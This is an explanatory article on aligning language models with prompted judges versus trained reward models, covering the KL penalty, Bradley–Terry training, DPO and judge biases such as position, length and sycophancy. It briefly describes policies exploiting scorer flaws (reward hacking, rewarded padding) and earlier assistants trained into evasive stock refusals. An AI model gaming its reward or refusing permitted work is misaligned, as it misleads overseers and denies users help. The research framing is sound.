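# Prompted value judgements and trained reward models as bases for aligning language models

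## What are the two sources of the training signal?

Aligning a language model means training it so that its answers meet some standard of good behaviour. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) described that standard as being helpful, honest and harmless, and conceded that all three qualities are at least somewhat subjective. Because no formula computes these qualities, a scorer gives each answer a number as a proxy for them, and training makes answers with high numbers more likely. That number is the training signal, and its grounding is the source of judgement it is ultimately based on.

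For open-ended answers, developers get the training signal from a prompted judge or a reward model. A prompted judge is a language model that they ask to score an answer, or to pick the better of two, without having trained it for that task. A reward model is one that they have trained on comparisons or ratings to score an answer to a request. It is often also a pretrained language model, with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Developers depend less on either source in mathematics and programming, where a program can check a final result or run the code. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that such checks capture only a narrow notion of quality and miss helpfulness, safety, tone and style.

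### From text prediction to a policy

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run a language model over trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjust its weights, the internal numbers that fix its behaviour, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that came next. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) write every stage of training as a coefficient multiplied by the direction in which the weights must move to make a token more probable. In pretraining that coefficient is always 1, so a sentence of abuse counts as much as a sentence from a careful encyclopaedia entry.

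Pretraining produces a model with broad knowledge but no particular tendency to write the answer a user would want. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) attributes this to the training objective, because predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from following instructions helpfully and safely. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) found that large pretrained models could nevertheless often pick the better of two answers when the choice was presented as a multiple-choice question, an ability that prompted judges depend on.

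Developers usually close part of the gap with supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good answers and the model learns to imitate them. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used about 13,000 training prompts for this stage. Such demonstrations are expensive, and for qualities like politeness or tone there is no single correct answer. People find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, which is the main reason developers came to rely on comparisons for alignment.

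During the training that follows, the model is called the policy. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions and receives rewards. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in a given situation. Here the situation is the request and the action is the whole answer. The policy is written π(y|x), the probability that the model assigns to answer y given request x.

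### One request, from scoring to update

Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. A participant asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another said it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and added that political positions change and that the user should check recent sources. The participant preferred the longer answer. The request, the two answers and the label recording this choice make up a preference pair. The pair does not include the reason for the choice, which may have been the correct name, the caution or the full sentences.

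Suppose that a policy in training could give either answer. The reinforcement learning loop samples an answer from the policy, obtains a score for it, and adjusts the weights. Say the scorer returns 1 for the Ramaphosa answer and 0 for the Zuma answer. Wang and colleagues derive the coefficient that now takes the place of pretraining's constant 1:

r(x, y) − β · log [ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

Here r is the score, π₀ is a frozen reference copy of the model, usually from just after fine-tuning, and β sets how strongly training keeps the policy close to that copy. At the start the policy and the reference are identical, so the logarithm is zero and the coefficient equals the score. Sampling the Ramaphosa answer makes it more probable. Because the probabilities must sum to one, the Zuma answer becomes less probable, even though sampling it changes nothing. As the Ramaphosa answer rises above its reference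 probability, the logarithm grows and reduces the coefficient. Averaged over many answers, this second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference. Developers include it because scorers are imperfect, and a policy that moves far enough from the reference may produce answers that score well because of those flaws.

At the balance point, each answer's final probability is proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r/β). In an invented example, the reference gives Zuma 60% and Ramaphosa 40%, with no other possible answers, and β is 0.5. If the scorer gives Ramaphosa 1 and Zuma 0, the Ramaphosa answer ends at about 83%. If the scorer wrongly reverses those scores, the Zuma answer ends at about 92%. Nothing in the loop corrects a bad score except the pull towards the reference.

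The scorer also runs without supervision for most of this stage. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts without human labels for reinforcement learning, and their reward model scored the responses.

### Who judges, and how the judgement arrives

Who makes a judgement is easily confused with how it reaches the training loop. The judgement can come from people, another model, or the policy itself. Developers can ask for it when it is needed, or they can store it beforehand in trained weights.

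The standard terms identify who gives the feedback but not how it becomes a reward. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) from reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) by the source of the feedback. But RLAIF covers two procedures, which may use the same judge. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that a language model can label pairs of answers to which developers then fit a reward model, or it can supply the reward directly. A trial that compares RLHF with direct scoring, in which the prompted judge's own score serves as the reward, changes both the judge and how its judgements become rewards, so the result cannot be attributed to either change alone.

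Researchers store human judgements for reuse because collecting a new one each time would cost too much. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) observed that a reinforcement learning system may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and that using a person as the reward function throughout would be "prohibitively expensive". Their contractors averaged three to five seconds per comparison and made several hundred to several thousand comparisons per task. A reward function learned from these comparisons generalised to the system's other behaviour, so people gave feedback on less than 1% of its interactions.

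*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) estimated that labelling with a language model cost less than a tenth as much as human annotation. At that price, a developer can consider having an AI judge evaluate each new answer during training instead of relying on stored judgements. Stored judgements still have the advantage that the judge can be large and slow, because it labels the dataset only once, whereas a judge inside the training loop has to run at every step. Lee and colleagues, at Google, labelled pairs for most of their experiments with the large version of the company's PaLM 2 model, but used the extra-small version for direct scoring to save computation.

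Stored judgements can also become outdated. Developers typically train a reward model on answers sampled from the initial policy. As training changes the policy, its answers resemble that sample less, and the scores become less dependable. Retraining the reward model on fresh answers helps but takes time. Christiano and colleagues continually refitted the reward function to all the comparisons collected so far, while the policy kept acting and people kept comparing clips of its behaviour. Direct scoring avoids this problem because the judge never learned from the old policy's answers, though it may still judge the new ones badly for other reasons.

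### Four arrangements

Combining the two questions gives four arrangements used in practice. The classic form of RLHF trains a reward model on human labels, which Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors to provide. A second arrangement also trains a reward model, but a prompted language model provides the labels. Bai and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, used this arrangement for harmlessness, with the language model judging responses against a constitution, a short written set of principles.

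Direct scoring uses no reward model. Lee and colleagues prompted a model to rate an answer from 1 to 10, then averaged the ten numbers, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. If the model put 70% on 8 and 30% on 9, the score would be 8.3. They then rescaled the scores to lie between −1 and 1. In one of their experiments, on helpful dialogue, the judge and the starting policy were the same checkpoint (the same saved set of weights), so the policy supplied its own training signal.

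The remaining arrangement uses a model that developers have trained to judge responses. The main type is the generative reward model, which writes out its reasoning before its verdict. *Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which the model writes that a response is helpful but contains a factual error, and therefore scores it 0.3.

| Arrangement | Who judges | Where the judgement sits during training | What a change of standard requires | Example |
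|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels, reward model | People | Reward model's weights | New human labels, then retraining | Ouyang and colleagues |
| AI labels, reward model | A prompted language model | Reward model's weights | New prompt, new AI labels, then retraining | Bai and colleagues, for harmlessness |
| Direct scoring | A prompted language model, sometimes the policy's own starting checkpoint | The prompt and the judge's general-purpose weights | New prompt | Lee and colleagues |
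| Trained judge | People or a model, through the judge's training data | The judge's weights, plus reasoning written at the time of use | Usually retraining, though a new prompt may do part of the work | Generative reward models |

Reward models trained on AI labels fall between the two sources. Their labels come from a prompted judge, so they inherit the judge's biases, and developers can change the standard without paying people to relabel the data. Once reinforcement learning starts, though, they behave like any other reward model. Their judgement is fixed in weights, is based on a finite set of pairs, and can become less accurate as the policy changes. Lee and colleagues describe training a reward model on AI labels as a form of distillation, in which one model is trained to reproduce another's outputs. Experiments are needed to find out which of the judge's properties the reward model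 keeps.

Real systems don't always fit the table's categories. Bai and colleagues trained one reward model on human labels for helpfulness and AI labels for harmlessness, and they started from an assistant that human feedback had already made helpful. Their result therefore depended heavily on human judgement, even though no person labelled an answer as harmful. They also noted that ordinary RLHF was already partly automated, since its reward comes from a model rather than from immediate human oversight. Direct preference optimisation fits none of the rows. It trains the policy on the preference pairs without a separate scorer, so the judgement is stored in the policy's own probabilities.

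The arrangements emerged over about six years. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues trained reward models on people's comparisons of video clips one or two seconds long. They used these models to train Atari-playing agents and simulated robots, one of which learned a backflip from about an hour of feedback. Researchers then applied the method to text, first for narrow tasks such as summarisation and by 2022, with Ouyang and colleagues, for instructions in general. In between, Askell and colleagues tested prompting as a baseline for alignment. They gave a model a 4,600-word prompt of 14 fictional conversations showing how a good assistant talks, and its alignment scores improved, more so for larger models. The prompt steered the assistant itself rather than setting up a judge, and they expected the approach to have limits, since a prompt might only lead a model to imitate some blend of its training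 text. AI feedback followed in 2022, when Bai and colleagues replaced the tens of thousands of human labels typical of RLHF with roughly ten principles. In 2023 Lee and colleagues compared AI labels directly with human ones and introduced their version of direct scoring. Liu and colleagues reported in 2026 that many systems using AI feedback still keep some human supervision to anchor quality.

### New values and new situations

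A scorer may have to handle two kinds of change. A new value changes which answer counts as better, even though the requests and answers stay the same. A new situation involves requests or answers unlike those the scorer was built on, judged by the same standard.

Suppose that both answers to the South African question had named the right president, one in two words and the other with the advice to check recent sources. A developer who values caution would prefer the longer answer. If the same developer later decides that such advice wastes the user's time, the label flips because the developer's values have changed, even though the facts have not. Such changes are routine because views of what is harmful vary between people and cultures, and Bai and colleagues thought that a model's principles should be adapted to where and how people use it. One of their reasons for building the method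 was to change the objective without collecting new human labels. Rewording a prompt is quicker than relabelling a dataset, but it works only if the judge interprets the new standard correctly and applies it.

Suppose an election brings in a new president. Accuracy is still the standard, but a reward model trained on last year's pairs may keep favouring the old name. A prompted judge can make the same mistake, since its knowledge also stops at some date unless the prompt supplies the news. Training also produces new situations. As the policy shifts, it writes answers that were rare or absent in the preference data, and Liu and colleagues stress that accuracy on the old distribution does not guarantee good behaviour on the new one. A reward model that learned to favour long, careful sentences, because the better answers in its data happened to have them, would fail in this way even if no one's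 values had changed.

Handling unfamiliar requests and adopting a new standard are different abilities, and each needs its own evidence. A reward model could rank answers to unfamiliar requests very well by the old standard and still be useless for a new one. A prompted judge might adopt a new standard immediately but apply it badly to a technical subject that its training barely covered. Some cases require both abilities. When people first ask for advice about a technology that did not exist when the labels were made, the facts are unfamiliar, and the people whose judgement is needed may not yet have decided what they value in it.

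## How does a prompt turn a language model into a judge?

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. So a developer can use it as a judge by writing a prompt that ends where a verdict should come and reading the probabilities of the possible verdicts.

### From prompt to preference

Lee and colleagues built their labelling prompts from up to four parts. A preamble describes the task, for instance by telling the model that it is an expert rater of summaries and should output 1 or 2 for the better one. A few worked examples may follow. The third part is the source text and the two candidates, numbered 1 and 2, and the last is an unfinished line such as "Preferred Summary=". The most likely continuation is a digit, so they use the model's probabilities for "1" and "2" at that point as its verdict.

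If developers want the model to reason first, they call it twice. The first prompt ends with a request to explain which summary is better. The developers then add the model's explanation and the unfinished line to the original prompt, and read the two probabilities as before.

The two probabilities rarely add up to one, because other tokens get a share too. Lee and colleagues rescaled them with a softmax, which here amounts to dividing each by their sum:

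P(first is better) = p("1") / [ p("1") + p("2") ]

In the earlier question about South Africa's president, suppose the prompt lists the Ramaphosa answer (A) first and the Zuma answer (B) second, and the judge gives 42% probability to "1", 18% to "2" and the rest to other tokens. Its preference for A is then 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.18) = 0.7. Recording 0.7 instead of "A wins" preserves the strength of the preference, and a reward model can later train on that number as a soft label.

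If the same judge is given the same answers with B first, it might give A only 0.4 instead of 0.7. The verdict then switches to B because the judge favours whichever answer comes first. This is order bias, often called position bias. Lee and colleagues ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results. Here the average for A is (0.7 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.55, a suitably weak label for a pair on which the two verdicts conflict.

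Reading a verdict from the first token works only if the model would have put its verdict there. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) tested five small open models in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, using a prompt that asked for exactly one character. On JudgeBench, a set of hard technical comparisons, three Qwen3 models would have started with something else on 12% to 49% of pairs. When forced to choose between the two verdict tokens on those pairs, they nearly always chose the answer shown first. Swapping the order of the answers reversed the forced verdict on 89.7% of 924 such pairs, compared with 47.5% when the models wrote out their answers. Accuracy changed by less than a percentage point in seven of ten conditions, because the judges were close to guessing on those pairs either way. Forcing a verdict therefore exaggerates order bias far more than it reduces the accuracy of the labels,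 at least in the Qwen3 family, the only one where the effect was large enough to measure. A developer can check for the problem by counting how often the most likely first token is a verdict, and let the model write out its answer only when that token is something else.

### Scoring one answer at a time

For direct scoring of summaries, Lee and colleagues' prompt described 1 as awful and 10 as perfect, and ended with "SCORE:". Written as a formula, their probability-weighted average is:

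s = Σ i · P(i), for i from 1 to 10

If the judge assigns a probability of 0.2 to a rating of 6, 0.5 to 7 and 0.3 to 8, the score is the weighted average, 1.2 + 3.5 + 2.4 = 7.1. Converting this linearly from a 1 to 10 scale to a −1 to 1 scale gives 2 × (7.1 − 1) / 9 − 1, or about 0.36.

A simpler method would take the most likely rating, which is 7. But a second answer with probabilities of 0.4 on 6, 0.5 on 7 and 0.1 on 8 would also get 7, although its average is only 6.7. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the two methods on four judges and found the average more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, the most likely ratings tied on 35% of comparisons, and the averages still picked the better answer in 69% of those.

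A rubric breaks the score into smaller verdicts. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the judge marks each criterion true or false. The reward is the total weight of the satisfied criteria divided by the total positive weight. For example, if the weights were 5, 3 and 2, an answer that satisfied only the first and last criteria would score 7 / 10 = 0.7.

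Zhang and colleagues also had the judge rate each criterion from 0 to 10, and trained small policies on medical and scientific questions using either these ratings or true/false marks. Ratings produced the better policy in 10 of 16 comparisons, and in seven of eight with GPT-OSS-20B, the stronger of their two judges. Yet that judge's ratings matched the majority verdict of three larger models less often than its true/false marks did. A less accurate format can therefore be more useful for training, probably because their algorithm learns from differences between several answers to the same request, and finer scores leave fewer ties. However, many of the margins were no larger than the variation between repeated runs. GPT-OSS-120B, which graded the finished policies, also comes from the same family as the stronger judge and may favour the same kinds of answers.

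### Judging under written principles

In Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues used prompting twice, first to rewrite answers and then to compare them.

The rewriting stage starts with an assistant trained only to be helpful and prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant recommends an app. When prompted to say what is harmful about its answer, the assistant writes that hacking into the network would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. It is then prompted to rewrite the answer, and it advises against the plan. Bai and colleagues ran four rounds of critique and revision for each prompt, drawing one of 16 principles at random each time. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions and ordinary helpful answers.

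The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were still generally less harmful. With the largest models, asking for a revision directly worked almost as well as asking for a critique first. The instruction to remove harm evidently contributed more to the improvement than the written critique did.

In the comparison stage, the fine-tuned model generated two answers to each of 182,831 provoking prompts. A separate model, usually one that had only been pretrained, then received the conversation, a randomly drawn principle and the two answers as options (A) and (B). One principle was to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The probabilities the model assigned to the two options were rescaled and used as labels. Bai and colleagues trained their reward model on these labels and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness.

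Soft labels worked much better than labels of 0 or 1. But when the judging model reasoned before answering, it usually favored one option explicitly in its text, which pushed the probabilities close to 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues therefore clamped the probabilities between 0.40 and 0.60, so that a label of 0.98 became 0.60. Without the clamp, the trained policy learned to give more extreme responses. Using many principles instead of one also made the reward model noticeably more robust.

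Crowdworkers judged the resulting policies less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than policies trained on human labels for harm. The resulting policies also hardly ever gave evasive replies, whereas those trained on human labels often refused with a stock phrase. But the comparison was uneven, because Bai and colleagues told the crowdworkers to prefer an explained objection to an evasion when both were equally harmless, while the human labels came from an earlier period in which workers had rewarded evasion. The two kinds of policy had therefore learned different standards, and the test applied the newer one. The result shows that a short text can convey a standard well enough to train on, but not that a model judges harm better than people do.

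### What the wording changes

When some of the trained policies became preachy, Bai and colleagues rewrote several principles to discourage overreaction, and judged from reading samples that this helped. In 2023, Lee and colleagues measured the effect of wording more systematically by comparing the preferences of Google's PaLM 2 with human preferences on 3,000 to 4,000 examples per task.

| Prompt | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
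|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Bare question, reasoning first | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| Bare question, two examples | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
| Detailed instructions | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Detailed instructions, reasoning first | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Detailed instructions, eight examples | 69.8% | not tested | not tested |

For summaries, the detailed instructions defined coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, much as a guide for human raters would. Combined with reasoning, they raised agreement with human raters by 1.9 points. Adding eight examples lowered agreement by far more than that, and Lee and colleagues suggest that examples distract a model that already understands the task. Examples did help with harmlessness, so no single prompt was best for every task. The choice of model mattered more than the wording. With the best summary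 prompt, agreement fell from 78.0% for the large PaLM 2 to 62.7% for the extra-small one. People labelling the same kind of data agree with one another 73% to 77% of the time, which suggests that the large model had little room left to improve. However, Lee and colleagues kept only the summary pairs on which the human rater was confident, and those were probably easier to judge.

In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026), who work for the evaluation company Composo AI, ran a similar test on newer models. They used RewardBench 2, a benchmark on which the judge must give the best of four answers the highest score. With the benchmark's standard prompt, which lists general qualities such as helpfulness and depth, GPT-5.4 was right on 71.7% of examples. Adding one sentence about what mattered for the type of question, such as valid steps and a correct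 final answer in mathematics, raised this to 74.7%. Averaging eight scores per answer without that sentence raised it to 81.5%. Using both methods raised it to 83.6%, at 5.3 times the original cost.

The extra sentence helped most in mathematics, where accuracy rose by 12 points, but made no clear difference on requests with exact formatting rules. Lail and Markham chose each sentence using the benchmark's category labels. Ordinary requests don't have these labels, so a developer would first need some way to sort requests by category. Much of the gain from averaging probably came from breaking ties, which counted as errors and fell from 20.4% of examples to 4.5%.

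Averaging had the opposite effect for Lee and colleagues. When they sampled 16 rationales at the most random setting and averaged the resulting preferences, agreement on summaries fell from 78.0% to 72.8%. The results may differ because the teams started from different baselines. Lail and Markham's baseline used a single sampled whole number, so repeating the call recovered some of the information that one sample discards. Lee and colleagues were already reading the probabilities, so extra samples mainly added worse rationales.

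### Judges that think first

Many recent models can write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) had three small Qwen 3 models pick the better of two answers with this thinking mode on and off. For the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, thinking raised accuracy from 60.1% to 78.8% on difficult chat comparisons and from 77.1% to 96.1% on reasoning tasks. Thinking took about 1.5 to 2.5 times as much computation as judging without it. Adding seven worked examples to the prompt instead took seven to nine times as much and improved accuracy less.

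Safety was the exception. A written rubric raised the same model's safety score from 84.2% to 95.3%, while thinking raised it only to 87.7%. The rubric specified what a correct refusal contains and penalised refusals of harmless requests. Jayarao and colleagues attribute its advantage to safety being a matter of policy, and a model cannot work out a developer's policy by thinking longer if nobody has written it down. Even with thinking, the smallest model scored below the 50% expected from random guessing on both difficult chat and safety.

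When Wang and colleagues tested averaged numerical ratings, however, asking for a brief explanation first lowered accuracy in 30 of 40 cases. The explanation narrowed the spread of the ratings, the same effect that had led Bai and colleagues to clamp their labels. Llama 3.1 8B scored 72.7% with an explanation and 79.3% without when it rated answers one at a time. When it chose the better of two answers, an explanation raised its score from 68.6% to 74.2%. This fits Jayarao and colleagues' result, which also came from small models choosing between two answers. Current thinking models may not lose accuracy when they give ratings, because they are trained to reason rather than just asked for a brief explanation. Lail and Markham had switched reasoning off, and they acknowledge that it might provide the same benefit as averaging.

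Zhang and colleagues tried having the judge give its verdict before its critique, so that the critique could not affect the verdict. This order gave the best policy in 12 of 16 settings, and its advantage was clearest with the weaker judge. They suspect that when a weak judge writes a mistaken critique first, the mistake carries over into the verdict. Many of the differences were again small, but the finding is a reason not to assume that writing a critique first improves the verdict.

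### Order, length and self-preference

Order bias is the easiest to measure, because a developer only has to swap the answers and ask again. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the large PaLM 2 chose the same position both times on 18% of pairs, and the extra-small version did so on 56%. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports inconsistency rates of 76.2% for Llama 3 8B, 44.4% for Qwen3 4B and 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on 1,120 pairs.

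More capable models show less of this bias, but they still show it. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models had to choose between an original research design and a copy with a planted flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the most visible order effects. When it chose correctly in only one of the two orders, its explanation for the correct choice identified the flaw 92% of the time, so it could evidently find the flaw but still chose the wrong design when the order was swapped.

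The direction of position bias also varies by model and task. The large PaLM 2 favoured the first answer, while the smaller versions favoured the second. GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026). When it compared summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), it chose whichever came second in both orders in 83% of the 329 cases where order affected its verdict. A developer therefore can't measure the bias once and apply the same correction to every model and task.

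The standard remedy for position bias is still to run both orders and average the results, which doubles the number of model calls. Averaging cancels the advantage an answer gets from its position, but it cannot produce a judgement that the model never made. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) compared four judges with the reference answers on JudgeBench. Their first verdicts were right on 60% to 69% of the pairs where the verdict stayed the same after a swap, but on only 47% to 51% of the pairs where it flipped. Verdicts on flipped pairs are therefore close to chance, and developers can drop these pairs or keep them with labels near 0.5.

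Direct scoring also avoids order bias, because the judge scores each answer separately. Claude Haiku 4.5 had by far the strongest order bias of the three judges in *BayesJudge*, but when it scored answers one by one in Lail and Markham's test, with averaging and added criteria, it reached 85.8%, the highest figure there.

Separate scoring does not address length bias, the tendency to favor longer answers. Jayarao and colleagues tested for this bias by taking pairs of answers with a verifiable winner and having another model pad the worse one. Thinking before judging was a partial remedy. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's verdict stayed the same in 73.9% of cases without thinking and 83.5% with it. In both modes, consistency was lower than for any other bias they tested.

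Lee and colleagues faced the same problem with human raters, because their trained policies wrote longer summaries than the baseline. They fitted a statistical model of how the ratio of lengths affected people's choices and used it to estimate the win rate at equal length. A developer can apply this correction to a judge's verdicts in an evaluation. In training, however, the policy would already have been rewarded for padding before the correction was applied, so a length penalty has to go into the reward itself.

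Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers or those of related models. It matters most in direct scoring when the judge and the policy start from the same checkpoint, as they did in one of Lee and colleagues' experiments. There is less evidence on self-preference than on the effects of answer order or length. Jayarao and colleagues added a sentence attributing one answer to "Qwen3", "ChatGPT" or "Human Expert", and their Qwen judge kept its verdict in 91.2% of cases without thinking and 93.2% with it. This measures the effect of a name, which a developer can remove by hiding who wrote each answer. A judge could still favour phrasing that resembles its own. Taking the judge from a different model family should reduce the risk, although models trained on similar text may share some of the same preferences.

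## How is a reward model trained, and what does it absorb?

A reward model usually starts as the same kind of pretrained language model that developers would prompt as a judge. They then train it on preference pairs until it tends to score the preferred answer in each pair higher. Its scores therefore depend both on those pairs and on what the language model had learned before this training.

### From predicting tokens to scoring answers

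As a language model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an activation, and updates the list layer by layer. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama, Meta's family of open models, the list has 4,096 entries. The last layer turns it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, using a separate set of 4,096 weights for each. A reward model needs only one such set, called the scalar head:

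r(x, y) = w · h(x, y)

Here h is the activation at the last token of answer y, and w is the scalar head. The dot means that the model multiplies h and w entry by entry and adds up the products. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) notes that the standard recipe discards the outputs at all earlier tokens. Everything that affects the score therefore has to fit into one activation.

The head holds a few thousand of the model's billions of weights. Liu and colleagues describe the usual practice as training the whole model along with the head, so that the activations change too. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trains a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on human comparisons and stops after a single pass through the data, because longer training gave worse results. Freezing the language model and training only a head takes less computation. *OR Else* (2026) does this with a 1-billion-parameter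 Llama model, a somewhat larger head and 8,000 pairs. The resulting reward model ranks only 60% to 61% of its own training pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Learning from comparisons

A preference pair says which answer is better but gives neither of them a number. The Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952, connects the two. It assumes that the probability of preferring answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their scores:

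P(A is better) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

The training loss for a pair is −log P, where P is the probability the model gives to the answer labelled better. Suppose a half-trained reward model scores the Ramaphosa answer at 1.2 and the Zuma answer at 0.2. The difference is 1, so P is 1 / (1 + e^−1), or 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. Equal scores would give a P of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. If the two scores were swapped, P would fall to 0.27 and the loss would rise to 1.31.

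Each training step widens the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses in proportion to 1 − P, where P is the probability the model assigns to the rater's choice. When the scores differ by one point, 1 − P is 0.27 if the model ranks the pair as the rater did and 0.73 if it reverses them. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs the model gets wrong. A tired or careless rater will have mislabelled some of these.

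The loss also works with soft labels. With a label of 0.7, which the prompted judge gave when it saw the Ramaphosa answer first, the loss is lowest when the scores differ by 0.85. A hundred people who split 70 to 30 over the same pair would produce the same difference. A small difference in scores can therefore mean that two answers are almost equally good, or that people disagree about which is better.

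The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores in a pair, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would fit the Ramaphosa pair exactly as well as 1.2 and 0.2. Because both answers in a pair respond to the same request, adding a constant to every score for one request doesn't change the loss either. A score of 3 therefore doesn't mean "acceptable", and an answer that scores 5 on one request isn't necessarily better than one that scores 3 on another. This doesn't affect the balance point described earlier, because the added constant multiplies all the answers' weights by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. But it is a problem for a developer who wants to use a fixed score as a cut-off for bad answers.

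### The implicit reward

At that balance point, an answer's final probability is proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r/β). Rearranging the formula gives the score that would have produced a given policy:

r(x, y) = β · log [ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ] + c(x)

The first term is the implicit reward, a scaled log-ratio of the probabilities that two models give to the same answer. The second term is the same for every answer to a request, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one score from another. In the earlier invented example, β was 0.5 and training moved the Ramaphosa answer from 40% to about 83% and the Zuma answer from 60% to about 17%. Their implicit rewards are 0.37 and −0.63. These differ by 1, as the original scores of 1 and 0 do, so the log-ratio recovers the difference between the scores but not the scores themselves.

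Direct preference optimisation (DPO) relies on this result. It replaces the explicit score in the Bradley–Terry loss with the implicit reward and trains the policy directly. The two kinds of reward match exactly only if training reaches the balance point. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, point out that a reward model takes its score from the last token, whereas the implicit reward adds up log-ratios over every token of the answer. The two may therefore rank unfamiliar answers differently.

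The formula applies to any two language models, including models not trained on preference labels. The log-ratio then describes the reward that would turn the first model into the second.

### What comes in with the labels

A preference pair leaves out the reason for the choice, so a reward model can learn any feature that tends to accompany the better answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested for such features in five open reward models, including the one that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time.

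To test for length bias, they took school mathematics problems and paired a wrong answer with a correct one that was either about as long or padded to well over twice the length. An older reward model, built on the DeBERTa language model, did no better than chance when the answers were about equally long, but often picked the correct answer once it was padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias and were more likely to choose the wrong answer when the correct one was padded. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers and had apparently overcorrected.

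All five models also scored confident wording higher. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%, and when both answers were wrong, the models gave the higher score to the one without the hedge. Training a policy on such scores would encourage it to drop the advice to check recent sources from its answer about South Africa's president.

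Fein and colleagues removed some of these effects without retraining. They subtracted the average activations for concise answers from the average for padded ones, which gave a direction that tracks length. Since the score is w · h, deleting that direction from h deletes its contribution to the score. Removing the directions for length, hedging and answer order together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

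The method failed on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that a reward model otherwise answered correctly, the model chose the wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time. Deleting a direction for agreement also made the models less likely to agree with users who were right.

Labels can affect how a reward model scores mentions of groups of people, as well as how it scores style. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, found that reward models gave very low scores to words such as "Jews" and "Black people", and suggested harmlessness training as a possible cause. Presumably many of the training answers that mentioned these groups were offensive, and raters rejected them for that reason.

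The labels don't fully explain a reward model's behaviour, though. Three of the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested came from one developer's training pipeline but were built on different language models. They followed a user's wrong suggestion 24%, 31% and 43% of the time. The model with the highest rate was also by far the smallest, so size may explain part of the difference.

### "Freedom" and "Love"

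Christian, Kirk and colleagues compared ten leading open reward models by having each one score every possible one-token answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" That meant about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma. One developer had trained two of the models, one built on Gemma and one on Llama 3, on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model gave its top scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama-based one to variants of "Freedom".

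Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They used the same ten reward models, six based on Llama and four on Gemma, with 54 variants of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They scored words from two dictionaries validated by psychologists rather than the full vocabulary. One dictionary lists words for both agency, meaning the pursuit of individual goals ("success", "capability"), and communion, meaning relationships with others ("friends", "family").

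When asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when they were asked for the worst thing, as one would expect if the scores reflect something like a value. The effect was of medium size (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations). Both groups still had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

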